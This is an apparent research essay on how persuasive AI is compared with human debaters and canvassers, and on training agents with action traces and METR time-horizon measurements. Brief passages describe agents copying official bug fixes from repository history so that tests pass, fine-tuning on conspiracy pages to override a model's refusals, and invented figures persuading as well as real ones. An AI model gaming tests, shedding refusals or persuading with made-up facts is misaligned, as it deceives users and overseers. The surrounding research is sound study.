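The 2025 results implied that AI might beat even expert persuaders, because it can produce so much information so quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in the 2026 study of elite debaters. Randomly chosen members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers in a four-round persuasion tournament by 7.2, and the debaters by 8.3. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders in the first two experiments exceeded the average for AI.

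The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the listener's view, and check what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made 54 percent more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be chance.

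The same experiment included an AI held to roughly the debaters' message length and speed.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | about 3 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | about 5 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | – |

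The debaters' claim counts are calculated from the reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54 percent. The first gap is larger than the 4.6 points given earlier because it is based only on the AI conversations from the debaters' experiment.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasive effect between AI and people. Listeners' ratings also fit this account. Restricting the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but their sense of being understood by only 7.

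The tie is harder to explain by the number of claims, because the coached debaters matched the restricted AI with fewer than half as many. Either their claims were better chosen or something else in their conversations made up the difference. The restriction also changed the number of claims, length and speed at once, so the experiment cannot isolate any of them as the cause.

AI was also better at changing behaviour. In the last experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Claude was told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

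Most of these effects faded. When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

### What kind of text could teach this?

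If persuasion depends largely on facts, reference text may matter as much as rhetoric. An AI arguing for free buses needs ridership figures, the cost of collecting fares, and examples of cities that have tried the policy. It could learn these from transport reports, news and encyclopedias, which are plentiful in filtered corpora. Sales copy is a less likely source, since a model trained only on commercial pages did badly on tests of general knowledge.

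But arguing for free buses takes more than facts about buses. The AI also has to select the facts that favour the policy, put them in a sensible order, and be ready to explain who will pay. Op-eds and debates provide millions of examples of people doing this. The experiments can't separate the effects of the two kinds of text, because every model in them was trained on both.

The findings on accuracy make reference text look less important than the claim counts suggest. In the comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Listeners also seemed largely unable to tell them apart, since the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up. If an invented figure persuades as well as a real one, the model depends less on knowledge and more on the habit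 of supplying a plausible figure where an argument needs one, which it can learn from published columns.

This is a guess about how models learn, based on what listeners respond to. Testing it would require training models on the same facts but different amounts of argument, as in the four-model experiment described earlier.

### How persuasive is a model before anyone trains it to persuade?

Models straight out of pretraining are hard to test because they continue a text rather than follow a request. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) report the nearest available test in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*. They fine-tuned 22 pretrained models, from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, on the same 10,000 general examples of instructions and answers, so that the models would follow requests without being trained specifically in political persuasion. Each model then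 wrote 30 messages of about 200 words on American political issues. The experiment also included two commercial models and had 25,982 participants.

A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. Messages from models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as those from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then among the best models available, and those written by human researchers. A pilot study suggests that the general examples contributed little to the models' persuasiveness. Llama 2 was equally persuasive, within the precision of the test, after training on any of three sets of examples, and it matched the version that its developer, Meta, had post-trained much more extensively.

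These results suggest that pretraining supplies nearly all of what a model needs to write a short persuasive message as well as a person does, but they do not show that persuasive text in the training data is responsible. Larger models did better, by about 0.9 points per doubling in size, but this advantage largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether a message was legible, on topic and on the correct side. A model could learn these general language skills from almost any prose. The researchers add that they observed these differences between models rather than assigning them at random, so the explanation is tentative.

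The finding that post-training matters more than scale is compatible with this, because it concerns what adds most to an existing ability rather than where the ability came from. In the 2025 experiments, the smaller Llama had an effect of about 6 points after general chat training and 9 with the reward model, so about two-thirds of the final effect was present before any training aimed at persuasion. Pretraining therefore seems to supply part of the skill itself, although a model needs some post-training before anyone can use it in conversation.

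Direct attempts to teach persuasion with persuasive text have had mixed results. The 2025 experiments found no clear gain, but *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* found a substantial one. The starting points may explain the difference. The second study began with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already modified to refuse fewer requests, but it still refused to make text more persuasive. Training it on conspiracy web pages overcame the refusals. However, the comparison model had therefore last been trained to continue conspiracy articles from their titles, so the persuasive examples may partly have restored its ability to argue for a given claim. Having participants read texts the Llama model wrote before the conspiracy training would have settled the question, but the study did not do this.

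The same study then tried preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the more persuasive of two arguments for the same claim. This made almost no further difference (0.03 standard deviations). The pairs came from the same collection of arguments as the earlier training, so there may have been little left to learn from them. The study had 835 participants, and the researchers did not register their plan in advance.

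Persuasive examples can also change how readily a model argues, which is easy to mistake for a change in skill. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 truthful arguments about harmless topics. They then had it talk with simulated users who doubted various claims, without asking it to persuade anyone. The share of replies that tried to persuade the user rose from 23 to 59 percent on conspiracy theories and from 59 to 72 percent on harmless matters of opinion, but barely changed on controversial topics. The fine-tuned model often took a side where the original had tended to describe several points of view.

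Chang and colleagues measured attempts to persuade rather than changes in people's opinions, so the new model may have been no better at persuading. But their result suggests that a large amount of opinion writing could teach a model to take sides by default, even if later training encourages balance.

### Reading about persuasion without practising it

A serious objection to the argument from training data is that the web contains persuasive writing but gives a model no practice at changing a live person's mind. A model can learn from text what people believe and what they are likely to write next, but it may not learn which sentence would make a particular person reconsider. Hiring enough people to practise on would be very expensive. If this objection is right, training data for persuasion is scarce, much as it is for long tasks, because the web doesn't record how readers reacted to what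 they read.

Corpus builders make the shortage worse. Khandelwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Content And Behavior Models*, point out that web corpora include blogs and forums but leave out the counts of likes, shares and replies. A widely used collection of 600,000 emails from the energy company Enron also doesn't record whether recipients opened a message or how long they spent reading it. The bus column would appear in a web corpus with no record of whether any councillor changed her vote.

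Some debates record whether an argument changed someone's mind. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark the replies that changed their minds. Researchers have paired successful arguments from these threads with unsuccessful ones. A model trained on enough of these pairs could in principle learn the difference.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary pretraining teaches a model little about persuasion. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) reports a test in which the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 picked the successful argument 53 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. The model saw paraphrases rather than the original arguments, which may have removed useful clues, and larger models might do better. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues made a model of this size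 about 50 percent more persuasive by adding a reward model. A model can apparently write persuasive arguments without being able to tell reliably which ones will persuade.

Models do better on persuasion tests when researchers add records of readers' reactions back to the training text. Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, searched 180 million posts by company accounts on Twitter for natural experiments, meaning pairs of posts from the same account, no more than 45 days apart, with similar content but very different numbers of likes. They found about 1.6 million pairs. Small models fine-tuned on these pairs outperformed models 13 to 100 times their size on the researchers' persuasion tests, and some of the improvement carried over to websites and debates. Likes are weak evidence of persuasion, though, because many of the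 people who like a company's post already favor the company.

Models can also practice persuasion without live listeners. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, turned records of people persuading each other into practice environments based on Bayesian persuasion, a theory in which one party chooses what information to reveal and the other updates its beliefs in response. Reinforcement learning in these environments significantly raised the scores of even small models. This shows that models can improve on a measure that substitutes for human listeners, but it is much weaker evidence that they would change more people's minds.

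Companies that run chatbots have a better source of feedback in their own logs. Hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots every week, and some of those conversations must begin with the user holding a firm opinion and end with the user abandoning it. A company could search for these conversations and train on them. Because this feedback is so easy to collect, it could explain why models are persuasive, instead of the persuasive text they read. The labels would be less reliable than ratings taken before and after a conversation, since people sometimes agree out of politeness or to end the discussion. But training the 2025 reward model took only 56,283 conversations, far fewer than a popular chatbot has. The researchers who compared AI with experts withheld most of their transcripts, partly because conversations labelled with their outcomes could be used to train persuasive models.

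General ability may also make much of this practice unnecessary. The models that beat the debaters were general-purpose systems prompted to use information, whereas the objection implies that models should have poor social skills until they practise on people. The systems' developers don't disclose all of their post-training, so some outcome data may have contributed, but the small open models of 2024 had no such training and still matched the persuasiveness of messages written by human researchers. The debaters lost despite years of practice with live audiences, and their results did not clearly improve with hours of feedback on which of their conversations had worked.

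## Does training on action traces make a model a competent agent?

Training on action traces makes a model a better agent, though the published experiments leave the size of the effect uncertain. *TRAJLONG* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, one with traces in its mid-training and one without. The version with traces fixed 54 percent of a set of real software faults, and the other fixed 42 percent. But the version with traces had also trained on 30 billion more tokens of ordinary text. Zeng and colleagues kept the amount of text equal and found a gain of about one point on a test of agent skills. Other models produced most of the traces in these experiments, so developers did not need a large record of human work to get started.

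### Keeping the attempts that succeed

The most direct way to make traces is to generate them with an existing model. One model proposes tasks, an agent attempts them, and a judge keeps the successful attempts. The judge can be another model or a program that checks the result. Researchers at Amazon have run such a pipeline on 150,000 tasks.

The hard part is finding tasks that take many steps but have an answer the judge can check. *REDSearcher*, which trains agents to research questions on the web, makes its tasks as follows:

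1. Software links facts from Wikipedia and other web pages into a network. A language model then writes a question whose answer depends on several facts from different pages.
2. A model tries to answer the question without searching. If it succeeds, the question is too easy and the team drops it.
3. The team also drops the question if the answer appears nowhere in the summaries of the top 50 search results, or if the question contradicts its own sources.
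4. A strong agent tries the question several times with search tools. The question survives if at least one attempt reaches the expected answer and no attempt turns up a different answer that also fits.
5. For fine-tuning, the team keeps one correct trace per question and discards traces with many failed actions.

Human annotators checked 500 of the questions and approved more than 85 percent of them. The questions are hard for both people and models. The annotators solved 47 percent when given 30 minutes to search, and the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 solved about 40 percent.

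The last filter may discard useful traces. A trace full of failed actions may be bad, but it may also show an agent noticing its mistakes and recovering, which finished text leaves out. Peng and colleagues filtered traces of agents doing software and office work more selectively. They rejected traces with too much repetition or too many errors, but treated recovery from an error as especially valuable.

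A judge can also keep attempts that it should reject. An agent asked to fix a bug might find the official fix in the project's later history and copy it, and the tests would still pass. *IQuest-Q1* therefore deletes that history, blocks commands that would fetch existing solutions, and audits the finished traces for cheating. For mid-training, it builds more than a million tasks from code repositories, has an agent attempt each one, and keeps the valid, complete traces.

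Another approach is to choose the solution before writing the task. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* describes how Meituan's researchers wrote small programs that act as tools and mapped which tools need another tool's output. Software picks a working sequence of tools, and a model writes a request that the sequence would satisfy. The researchers then run the sequence and check the final state of the database, which is more reliable than using a language model to judge whether an attempt succeeded.

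### Writing the reasoning without the tools

Running real searches for millions of questions is expensive, so in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models write reasoning and actions but did not carry out the actions.

The team, at the Chinese company Alibaba, first collected facts from web pages, old search results and discarded traces, and filed them under the people, places and things they concern. One example uses three facts filed under "Paris": the number of visitors to the Louvre in 2024, a political row about bedbugs in 2023, and a list of aircraft orders at the 2025 Paris air show. A model used them to write a single question about which buyer at the show placed as many firm orders as options. The question describes the city and the year only through clues about the museum and the bedbugs. The answer is Riyadh Air, with 25 of each.

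A model then writes an analysis of the question and the first action it would take, such as a search query. The team knows which facts the question came from, so a second model can judge, without running the action, whether it would probably find them. The team discards the actions that fail this check. Su and colleagues concentrate on the first step because they found that good reasoning there correlates with finishing the task. They also prefer one analysis for each of many questions to many analyses of one question, because analyses of the same question tend to repeat each other.

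To produce text that teaches the later stage, when an agent has its evidence and must reach a conclusion, the team has a model break the question into parts and guess the answers from memory. The model then receives the relevant facts and corrects its reasoning. The team withholds the facts at first because a model that has them tends to string them together mechanically. A third kind of text starts from existing traces and adds alternative actions at each step, which turns each trace into a series of choices.

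Working offline let the team train on about 300 billion tokens in two stages, although this total includes other text about knowledge and reasoning. It is far larger than the other collections here. But the invented first steps are not full action traces, because they contain no observations. They can teach a model to choose a sensible first search, but not what to do when the search finds nothing.

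### Working backwards from finished software

Zeng and colleagues made traces from about 300,000 finished software projects on GitHub. For each project, they used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, to simulate how somebody could have built it. The model first plays a lead programmer, who describes what the project should do and plans the order in which to create the files. It then plays an assistant for each file, who thinks about the file's structure, opens any other files needed, and writes the new one.

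A model generating such a trace unaided would soon invent files that do not exist, so the team gives it the project's real folder structure and a map of which files depend on which. Whenever the simulated assistant opens or writes a file, the team replaces the model's version with the real contents, so the finished trace contains real code alongside invented thoughts.

The team then improves the thoughts by a search. A useful thought should make the code that follows it easier to predict, so for a real piece of code x they look for the thought

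z* = argmax log p(x | z),

the one that gives the code the highest probability. In practice, a model writes two alternatives for each thought, and the team adopts one if it makes the real code more likely. They repeat this for three rounds. The thoughts become longer as well as more helpful, and the average project grows from 4,866 tokens of plain code to 12,083 tokens of trace.

These histories are unrealistically smooth, like the pull requests that *daVinci-Dev* rebuilt. The imaginary programmer can open and write files but cannot run anything, and writes every file in its final form on the first attempt. Such a trace could teach a model to plan a project and to look things up before writing, but could hardly teach it to debug.

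### Which tokens the model learns to predict

A trace mixes the agent's words with replies from the computer, and developers have to decide whether the model should learn to predict both. Peng and colleagues write the training loss in a form that covers either choice:

L = −(1 / Σ mₜ) Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Here xₜ is the token at position t. The mask mₜ is 1 if the model is trained to predict that token and 0 if the token serves only as context. When every mₜ is 1, this is ordinary next-token prediction, averaged over the trace. In the usual masked version, mₜ is 0 for the instructions, the user's request and everything the computer returns.

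The earlier example of a repair to a bus timetable app, shortened to four steps, shows the effect. The token counts are invented.

| Step | The agent writes (mₜ = 1) | Tokens | The computer replies (mₜ = 0) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the code for "clock change" | 40 | A list of matching files | 300 |
| 2 | Opens the timetable file | 30 | The contents of the file | 2,000 |
| 3 | Changes a line and runs the tests | 80 | Error messages from two failed tests | 900 |
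| 4 | Undoes the change, writes a different fix and runs the tests | 150 | A report that all tests pass | 100 |

With another 200 tokens of instructions at the start, the trace has 3,800 tokens, and the agent wrote 300 of them. The masked loss averages over those 300. Without the mask, the agent's tokens would make up only 8 percent of the average, and the model would mostly be trained to predict file contents.

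A masked token still affects what the model learns, because it remains in the context for later predictions. At step 4, the model predicts the new fix with the error messages in its context, so it learns to use them without being trained to write them.

The mask separates the agent's words from the computer's, but not good actions from bad ones. The failed fix in step 3 counts towards the loss just as the successful fix in step 4 does, so the model learns to make the mistake as well as to correct it. A developer could set mₜ to 0 for the failed fix, so that the model still reads it but isn't trained to produce it. This is possible in *IQuest-Q1* because its masks apply to individual tokens.

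Masking did not clearly help when Peng and colleagues tried it in mid-training. Trained on the same traces, the unmasked model fixed 53.6 percent of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real problems in open-source software, and the masked model fixed 53.2 percent. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the unmasked model scored 35.9 percent and the masked model 33.9 percent. The masked model did better on a test of financial research, scoring 42.2 compared with 40.9.

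One possible reason is that predicting the computer's replies teaches a model how software behaves, which helps it choose actions. Another is that the masked model had less to learn from. Both models read 10 billion tokens of traces, and if those traces resembled the example above, the mask would have left only 0.8 billion tokens to predict. Developers disagree about masking. Zeng and colleagues mask the computer's replies, while *ZGCM-1* predicts everything in mid-training and introduces the mask in fine-tuning.

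### The same model with and without traces

The most useful experiments train one model with traces in its mid-training and another without, then compare them on the same test.

| Experiment | Parameters | Trace tokens | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, raw traces | 14 billion | 10 billion | SWE-bench Verified | 42.1 | 53.6 |
| Peng and colleagues, reworked traces | 14 billion | 10 billion | SWE-bench Verified | 42.1 | 54.4 |
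| Peng and colleagues, reworked traces | 30 billion | 10 billion | SWE-bench Verified | 36.5 | 51.1 |
| *REDSearcher* | 30 billion | Not given | Average of four research tests | 44.8 | 47.4 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 8 billion | 2.4 billion | APTBench | 29.0 | 30.1 |
| *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* | 560 billion | Part of 540 billion | τ²-Bench | Lower | Higher |

The table omits *IQuest-Q1*, a 320-billion-parameter model, because its developers report no version trained without traces, so we can't determine from its scores what the million tasks contributed.

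The "reworked" traces are the main invention of Peng and colleagues, who turn each trace into long reading exercises. The model has to find one passage among many similar ones, combine evidence from different points in the work, or reconstruct a file after a series of edits. For the timetable app, it might have to work out what the changed line looked like before the programmer undid her first fix. Compared with raw traces, the reworked traces added 0.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 0.5 on SWE-bench Pro. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the reworked version also scored higher on the other five tests in the comparison.

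Training on ten billion tokens of traces did not make a 14-billion-parameter model a competent agent in any general sense. On harder tasks, its scores stayed low even where they rose sharply. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where an agent works through a computer's command line, doubled from 7 to 14 percent. On a test of building a whole program from a written description, its score rose from 6 to 15. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, it slipped from 12.5 to 11.8.

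*REDSearcher* divides mid-training into parts, which helps show where the gain came from. It first trains separate skills, such as picking out relevant facts from cluttered pages and planning a search. This raised the average of the four tests from 42.8 to 44.8. Adding tool use and long traces raised it to 47.4. All of the second increase came from the English and Chinese versions of BrowseComp, which rose by 3.5 and 8.9 points. Scores on the other two tests fell slightly, so the traces apparently taught the model to keep going through long searches rather than making it better at everything.

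In the LongCat team's comparison, the model that had seen traces did better at simulated customer-service work. The team reports the result as a chart of pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and does not state the size of the gain. Pass@k matters for the next stage of training, reinforcement learning, because a model must complete a task at least occasionally to get any reward to learn from.

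Zeng and colleagues report the smallest effect, but their comparison is the fairest. They continued training the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on two versions of a 20-billion-token dataset that differed in only 12 percent of the tokens. That 12 percent was plain code from GitHub projects in one version and reconstructed traces from the same projects in the other. The model trained on traces did better, even though traces are longer than code and the same number of tokens therefore covered fewer than half as many projects.

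The models trained on traces had only a small lead, though. APTBench tests parts of an agent's work, such as locating a fault or choosing a tool, before any post-training. Traces raised the average score from 29.0 to 30.1, and traces with improved thoughts raised it only to 29.7. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the model trained on code solved 57 and the one trained on improved traces solved 61, a difference that could easily be chance. On the part of APTBench that tests writing open-ended research plans, the score fell from 16.1 to 13.4 with traces and to 10.4 with improved traces, which is surprising for data meant to teach planning.

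### Extra training, the format or the teacher?

Much of the large gains in the table may come from extra training. In the comparison by Peng and colleagues, the model without traces went straight from pretraining to fine-tuning. The other was first trained on 40 billion tokens, of which 30 billion were ordinary code, books, web pages, mathematics and instructions. The main comparison has no third model given extra training on ordinary text alone, so it doesn't show how much of the 11.5-point gain came from the traces. *REDSearcher* has the same weakness, because each part of its mid-training also adds training.

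Another experiment by Peng and colleagues avoids this problem. They skipped mid-training and replaced 30 percent of the fine-tuning data with reworked traces, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 24.2 to 31.1, more than half the gain from the full mid-training. Extra training can't explain this gain, because both models trained on the same number of tokens. However, the original fine-tuning data already included agent traces, so the test shows the value of using different trace data, not the value of having any.

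Most of these experiments compare models that saw traces only late in training with models that also saw them earlier, so they probably underestimate the total contribution of traces. Alibaba's released version of the 14-billion-parameter model fixed 18 percent of the faults in SWE-bench Verified. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model on a mixture with plenty of agent data, it fixed 42 percent, a larger gain than the one from mid-training. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of traces either, because the two versions differ in all of their post-training.

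The subject of the traces seems to matter less than one might expect. When Peng and colleagues used only traces of searching for information in mid-training, the model still fixed 50.3 percent of the software faults, compared with 52.4 percent for traces of programming. With search traces alone, the model achieved seven-tenths of the gain it achieved with the combined traces. Perhaps long tasks of different kinds require some of the same skills, such as remembering what an earlier step revealed. But the ordinary text in the mixture included code, which could have produced the same pattern.

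Some of what a model learns from traces is just the format. An agent has to name a tool and supply its inputs exactly as the surrounding software expects, so a model may choose the right file to open and still fail to open it because the format is wrong. *ZGCM-1* reports that agents did substantially worse when the format in training differed from the one in use. *IQuest-Q1* made 35 faulty tool calls in a single long task because the tools had unfamiliar names and inputs, and its developers traced the problem to training data that leaned heavily towards one format.

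Format is unlikely to explain the gains from mid-training, though. Peng and colleagues gave every version the same fine-tuning afterwards, and so did *REDSearcher*. Fine-tuning on traces would have taught all of the models how to call a tool, so the gains more likely come from skill in using the tool's results.

The teacher model's influence is the hardest to rule out. In the reconstruction experiment, an older model trained on thoughts that a newer, stronger model wrote about each project, while the comparison model trained only on the code. Some of the one-point gain could therefore come from the teacher's explanations rather than their arrangement as a history of actions. To test this, the teacher could write a manual for each project with the same number of tokens as the trace. If the manuals helped as much as the traces, the trace format would have contributed nothing to the gain.

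None of these agent studies made that comparison. Lee and colleagues made a similar one in their arithmetic experiment with tiny models, and the form of the text mattered a great deal. For agents, the two comparisons that held the amount of training constant showed gains of about one point and about seven points. They used different tests, and both involved a teacher. I expect the trace form to have a real effect, but one well below the 11.5 points in the headline comparison.

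### Agent data on its own

*ZGCM-1* reports that fine-tuning its 7-billion-parameter model on agent data alone made the model worse at interacting with its tools and surroundings. The paper attributes this to agents' reliance on general abilities, such as reasoning in steps and following precise constraints. The result suggests that a shortage of traces is not the only thing holding agents back.

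The team trained one model on general examples first and agent examples afterwards, and another on both mixed together throughout. The model trained on the mixture became the better agent. The order matters because a model tends to lose abilities that its latest training doesn't exercise. In the final mixture, agent data made up only 3.5 percent of the fine-tuning examples. The rest covered mathematics, science, code, conversation and general instructions.

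This fine-tuning result shows that much of an agent's ability comes from data other than traces, though it does not show that more traces in pretraining would do harm. An agent repairing the timetable app needs to know how time zones work and to understand the user's complaint, and ordinary text teaches both. For the same reason, the developers of the other models trained mostly on text other than traces. Peng and colleagues used three tokens of background text for every token of trace, and general text made up 70 percent of the training data in the reconstruction experiment.

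### Who taught the first agents?

The gains from traces are evidence for the scarcity claim. Models trained on 10 billion tokens of traces improved substantially on software tasks, although a 24-trillion-token web corpus is about 2,400 times larger. Such a small addition is most likely to have a large effect when it supplies something the rest of the data lacks.

But models did most of the work in these traces. Agents attempted the tasks for *IQuest-Q1* and *REDSearcher*, and a language model generated synthetic histories for the GitHub projects. Each of these models could already act to some extent. Each may have learned from the traces of an earlier model, which learned from a still earlier one, but the first model in the chain had no capable agent to learn from. It must have learned enough from ordinary text and code to begin acting, with at most a modest number of human demonstrations.

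Checking is what turns a poor agent into a useful teacher. Suppose an agent solves 40 percent of tasks, roughly what DeepSeek-V3.2 managed on the *REDSearcher* questions. If it tries each task four times and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once on

1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87,

or 87 percent of the tasks. A developer who keeps only successful attempts then has correct traces for most of the tasks, from an agent that usually fails. Real attempts are less independent than this, because an agent that misunderstands a question tends to misunderstand it every time. The principle still holds, and the new information comes from the check rather than from a human record.

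Reinforcement learning applies the same principle to the agent's own attempts, without a separate teacher. In *REDSearcher*, reinforcement learning raised the average score from 47.4 to 51.3, a larger gain than the 2.6 points from adding tool use and long traces to mid-training. It also cut the agent's average number of tool calls from 101 to 90. However, the LongCat team argues that a model needs to train on some traces first, so that it doesn't waste its early attempts.

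Developers therefore needed tasks with checkable answers, places to attempt them, and a model that succeeded often enough to be worth checking, which looks like a different shortage from the one in the original argument. Erdil and colleagues similarly thought the practice environments were too few and too crude. The lack of human traces on the web did not prevent agents from being developed, but it could have delayed them, because developers had to build all of this before they could make their own traces.

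Models supplied most of the actions in these traces, but people also contributed indirectly by supplying much of the material that determines whether an action was right. They wrote the 300,000 software projects and the Wikipedia articles that the search questions are based on. *IQuest-Q1* bases some of its later training tasks on problems that programmers reported and on patterns from users' logs with identifying details removed.

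An agent's success is easiest to check in software and factual research, where code can pass a test or an answer can match a known one. When an agent plans a conference, a judge can confirm that it booked a room, but not that it chose the right speakers or dealt sensibly with one who cancelled. Records of experienced people would be most valuable for this kind of work, which also has the fewest public records.

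A large developer could afford to collect enough human recordings for a direct test. Shen and colleagues collected 6 billion tokens of web task recordings, and the experiment by Peng and colleagues used 10 billion tokens. At the rough cost assumed earlier for recording office work, 10 billion tokens would cost about $5 million. The developer could train one model on a human collection of that size and another on the same number of tokens from agents doing the same tasks. If the human recordings produced a clearly better agent, their scarcity would still be holding models back.

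## Do models' strengths and weaknesses follow the data, or something else?

The ease of getting feedback on a task predicts how well models do it somewhat better than the supply of action records does, in the few cases where the two predictions differ. Models have become good at mathematics and unfamiliar games, which have few records of people's actions but are easy to score automatically. In AI research, Anthropic's model Claude Fable beat the human record in a contest where a training run lasts two seconds, but gained almost nothing on a problem that needed long experiments. Most of models' strengths and weaknesses fit both explanations, however. Software and persuasion have plentiful records and easy feedback, while long office jobs and open-ended research have neither.

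### Where agents stood in November 2026

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, estimates time horizons by paying skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and averaging the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. A simple form of the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, h measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

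*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The earliest figures in the table below come from *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and those for the two Opus models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

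| Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 50 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | Nearly 2 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours |
| Best public models (November 2026) | Up to 27 hours |

The longest horizons are the least certain. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The November figure comes from a different set of tasks, so the measured growth since early 2025 is approximate.

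METR now estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on an earlier update, found the same pace, up from roughly threefold a year before 2024. It links the faster growth to the expansion of reinforcement learning and predicts that growth will slow once that training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. This supports the feedback explanation, since reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. But developers were also adding agent traces to mid-training in 2025 and 2026, so the timing fits the data explanation as well.

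Progress on unfamiliar tasks was even faster. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in interactive environments it has not seen before and must work out for itself. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the best models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup.

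Agents do worse when success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may not last.

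### Patel's bets on computer use

In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his small company's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week. The job includes finding receipts on different websites, emailing people for missing invoices and submitting the form. He expected impressive demonstrations of computer use in 2026 and 2027, but he didn't expect an AI to complete a week-long project in those years. He also gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn a white-collar job while doing it, as easily and quickly as a person.

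The missing corpus of computer use was only one of his reasons for caution. Another was that an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had done a task correctly, so every practice attempt uses a lot of computation. He also thought that simple ideas take a long time to get working, citing the two years between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. His essay therefore gives both the data explanation and its main rival.

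Agents can now do many of the steps in such a job. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes a July 2026 experiment in which agents had a computer, a budget and several days to write a research paper. The agents submitted drafts to reviewing websites through a browser, collected the reviews from a Gmail account and fixed faults on rented machines. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, a similar agent built an iPhone app and released it without help.

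Whole jobs are still harder. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's index of general ability.

Figures from inside AI companies also suggest that benchmarks overstate what agents can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google reported about their own use of AI. At a success rate of 80 percent, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months, as they do on METR's tasks, a factor of 33 would mean a lag of about 18 months. The lag could be longer, because Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more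 slowly than such projections between June and October.

So far, these results fit Patel's forecast better than that of the two Anthropic researchers who expected an agent to do a person's taxes by the end of 2026. It is too early to judge his bet on 2028. The 27-hour horizon is close to a 40-hour working week, and at the current rate it would pass 40 hours in about two months. But an agent with a 40-hour horizon would still fail half the time on self-contained software tasks of that length, and a business needs its taxes to be right nearly every time.

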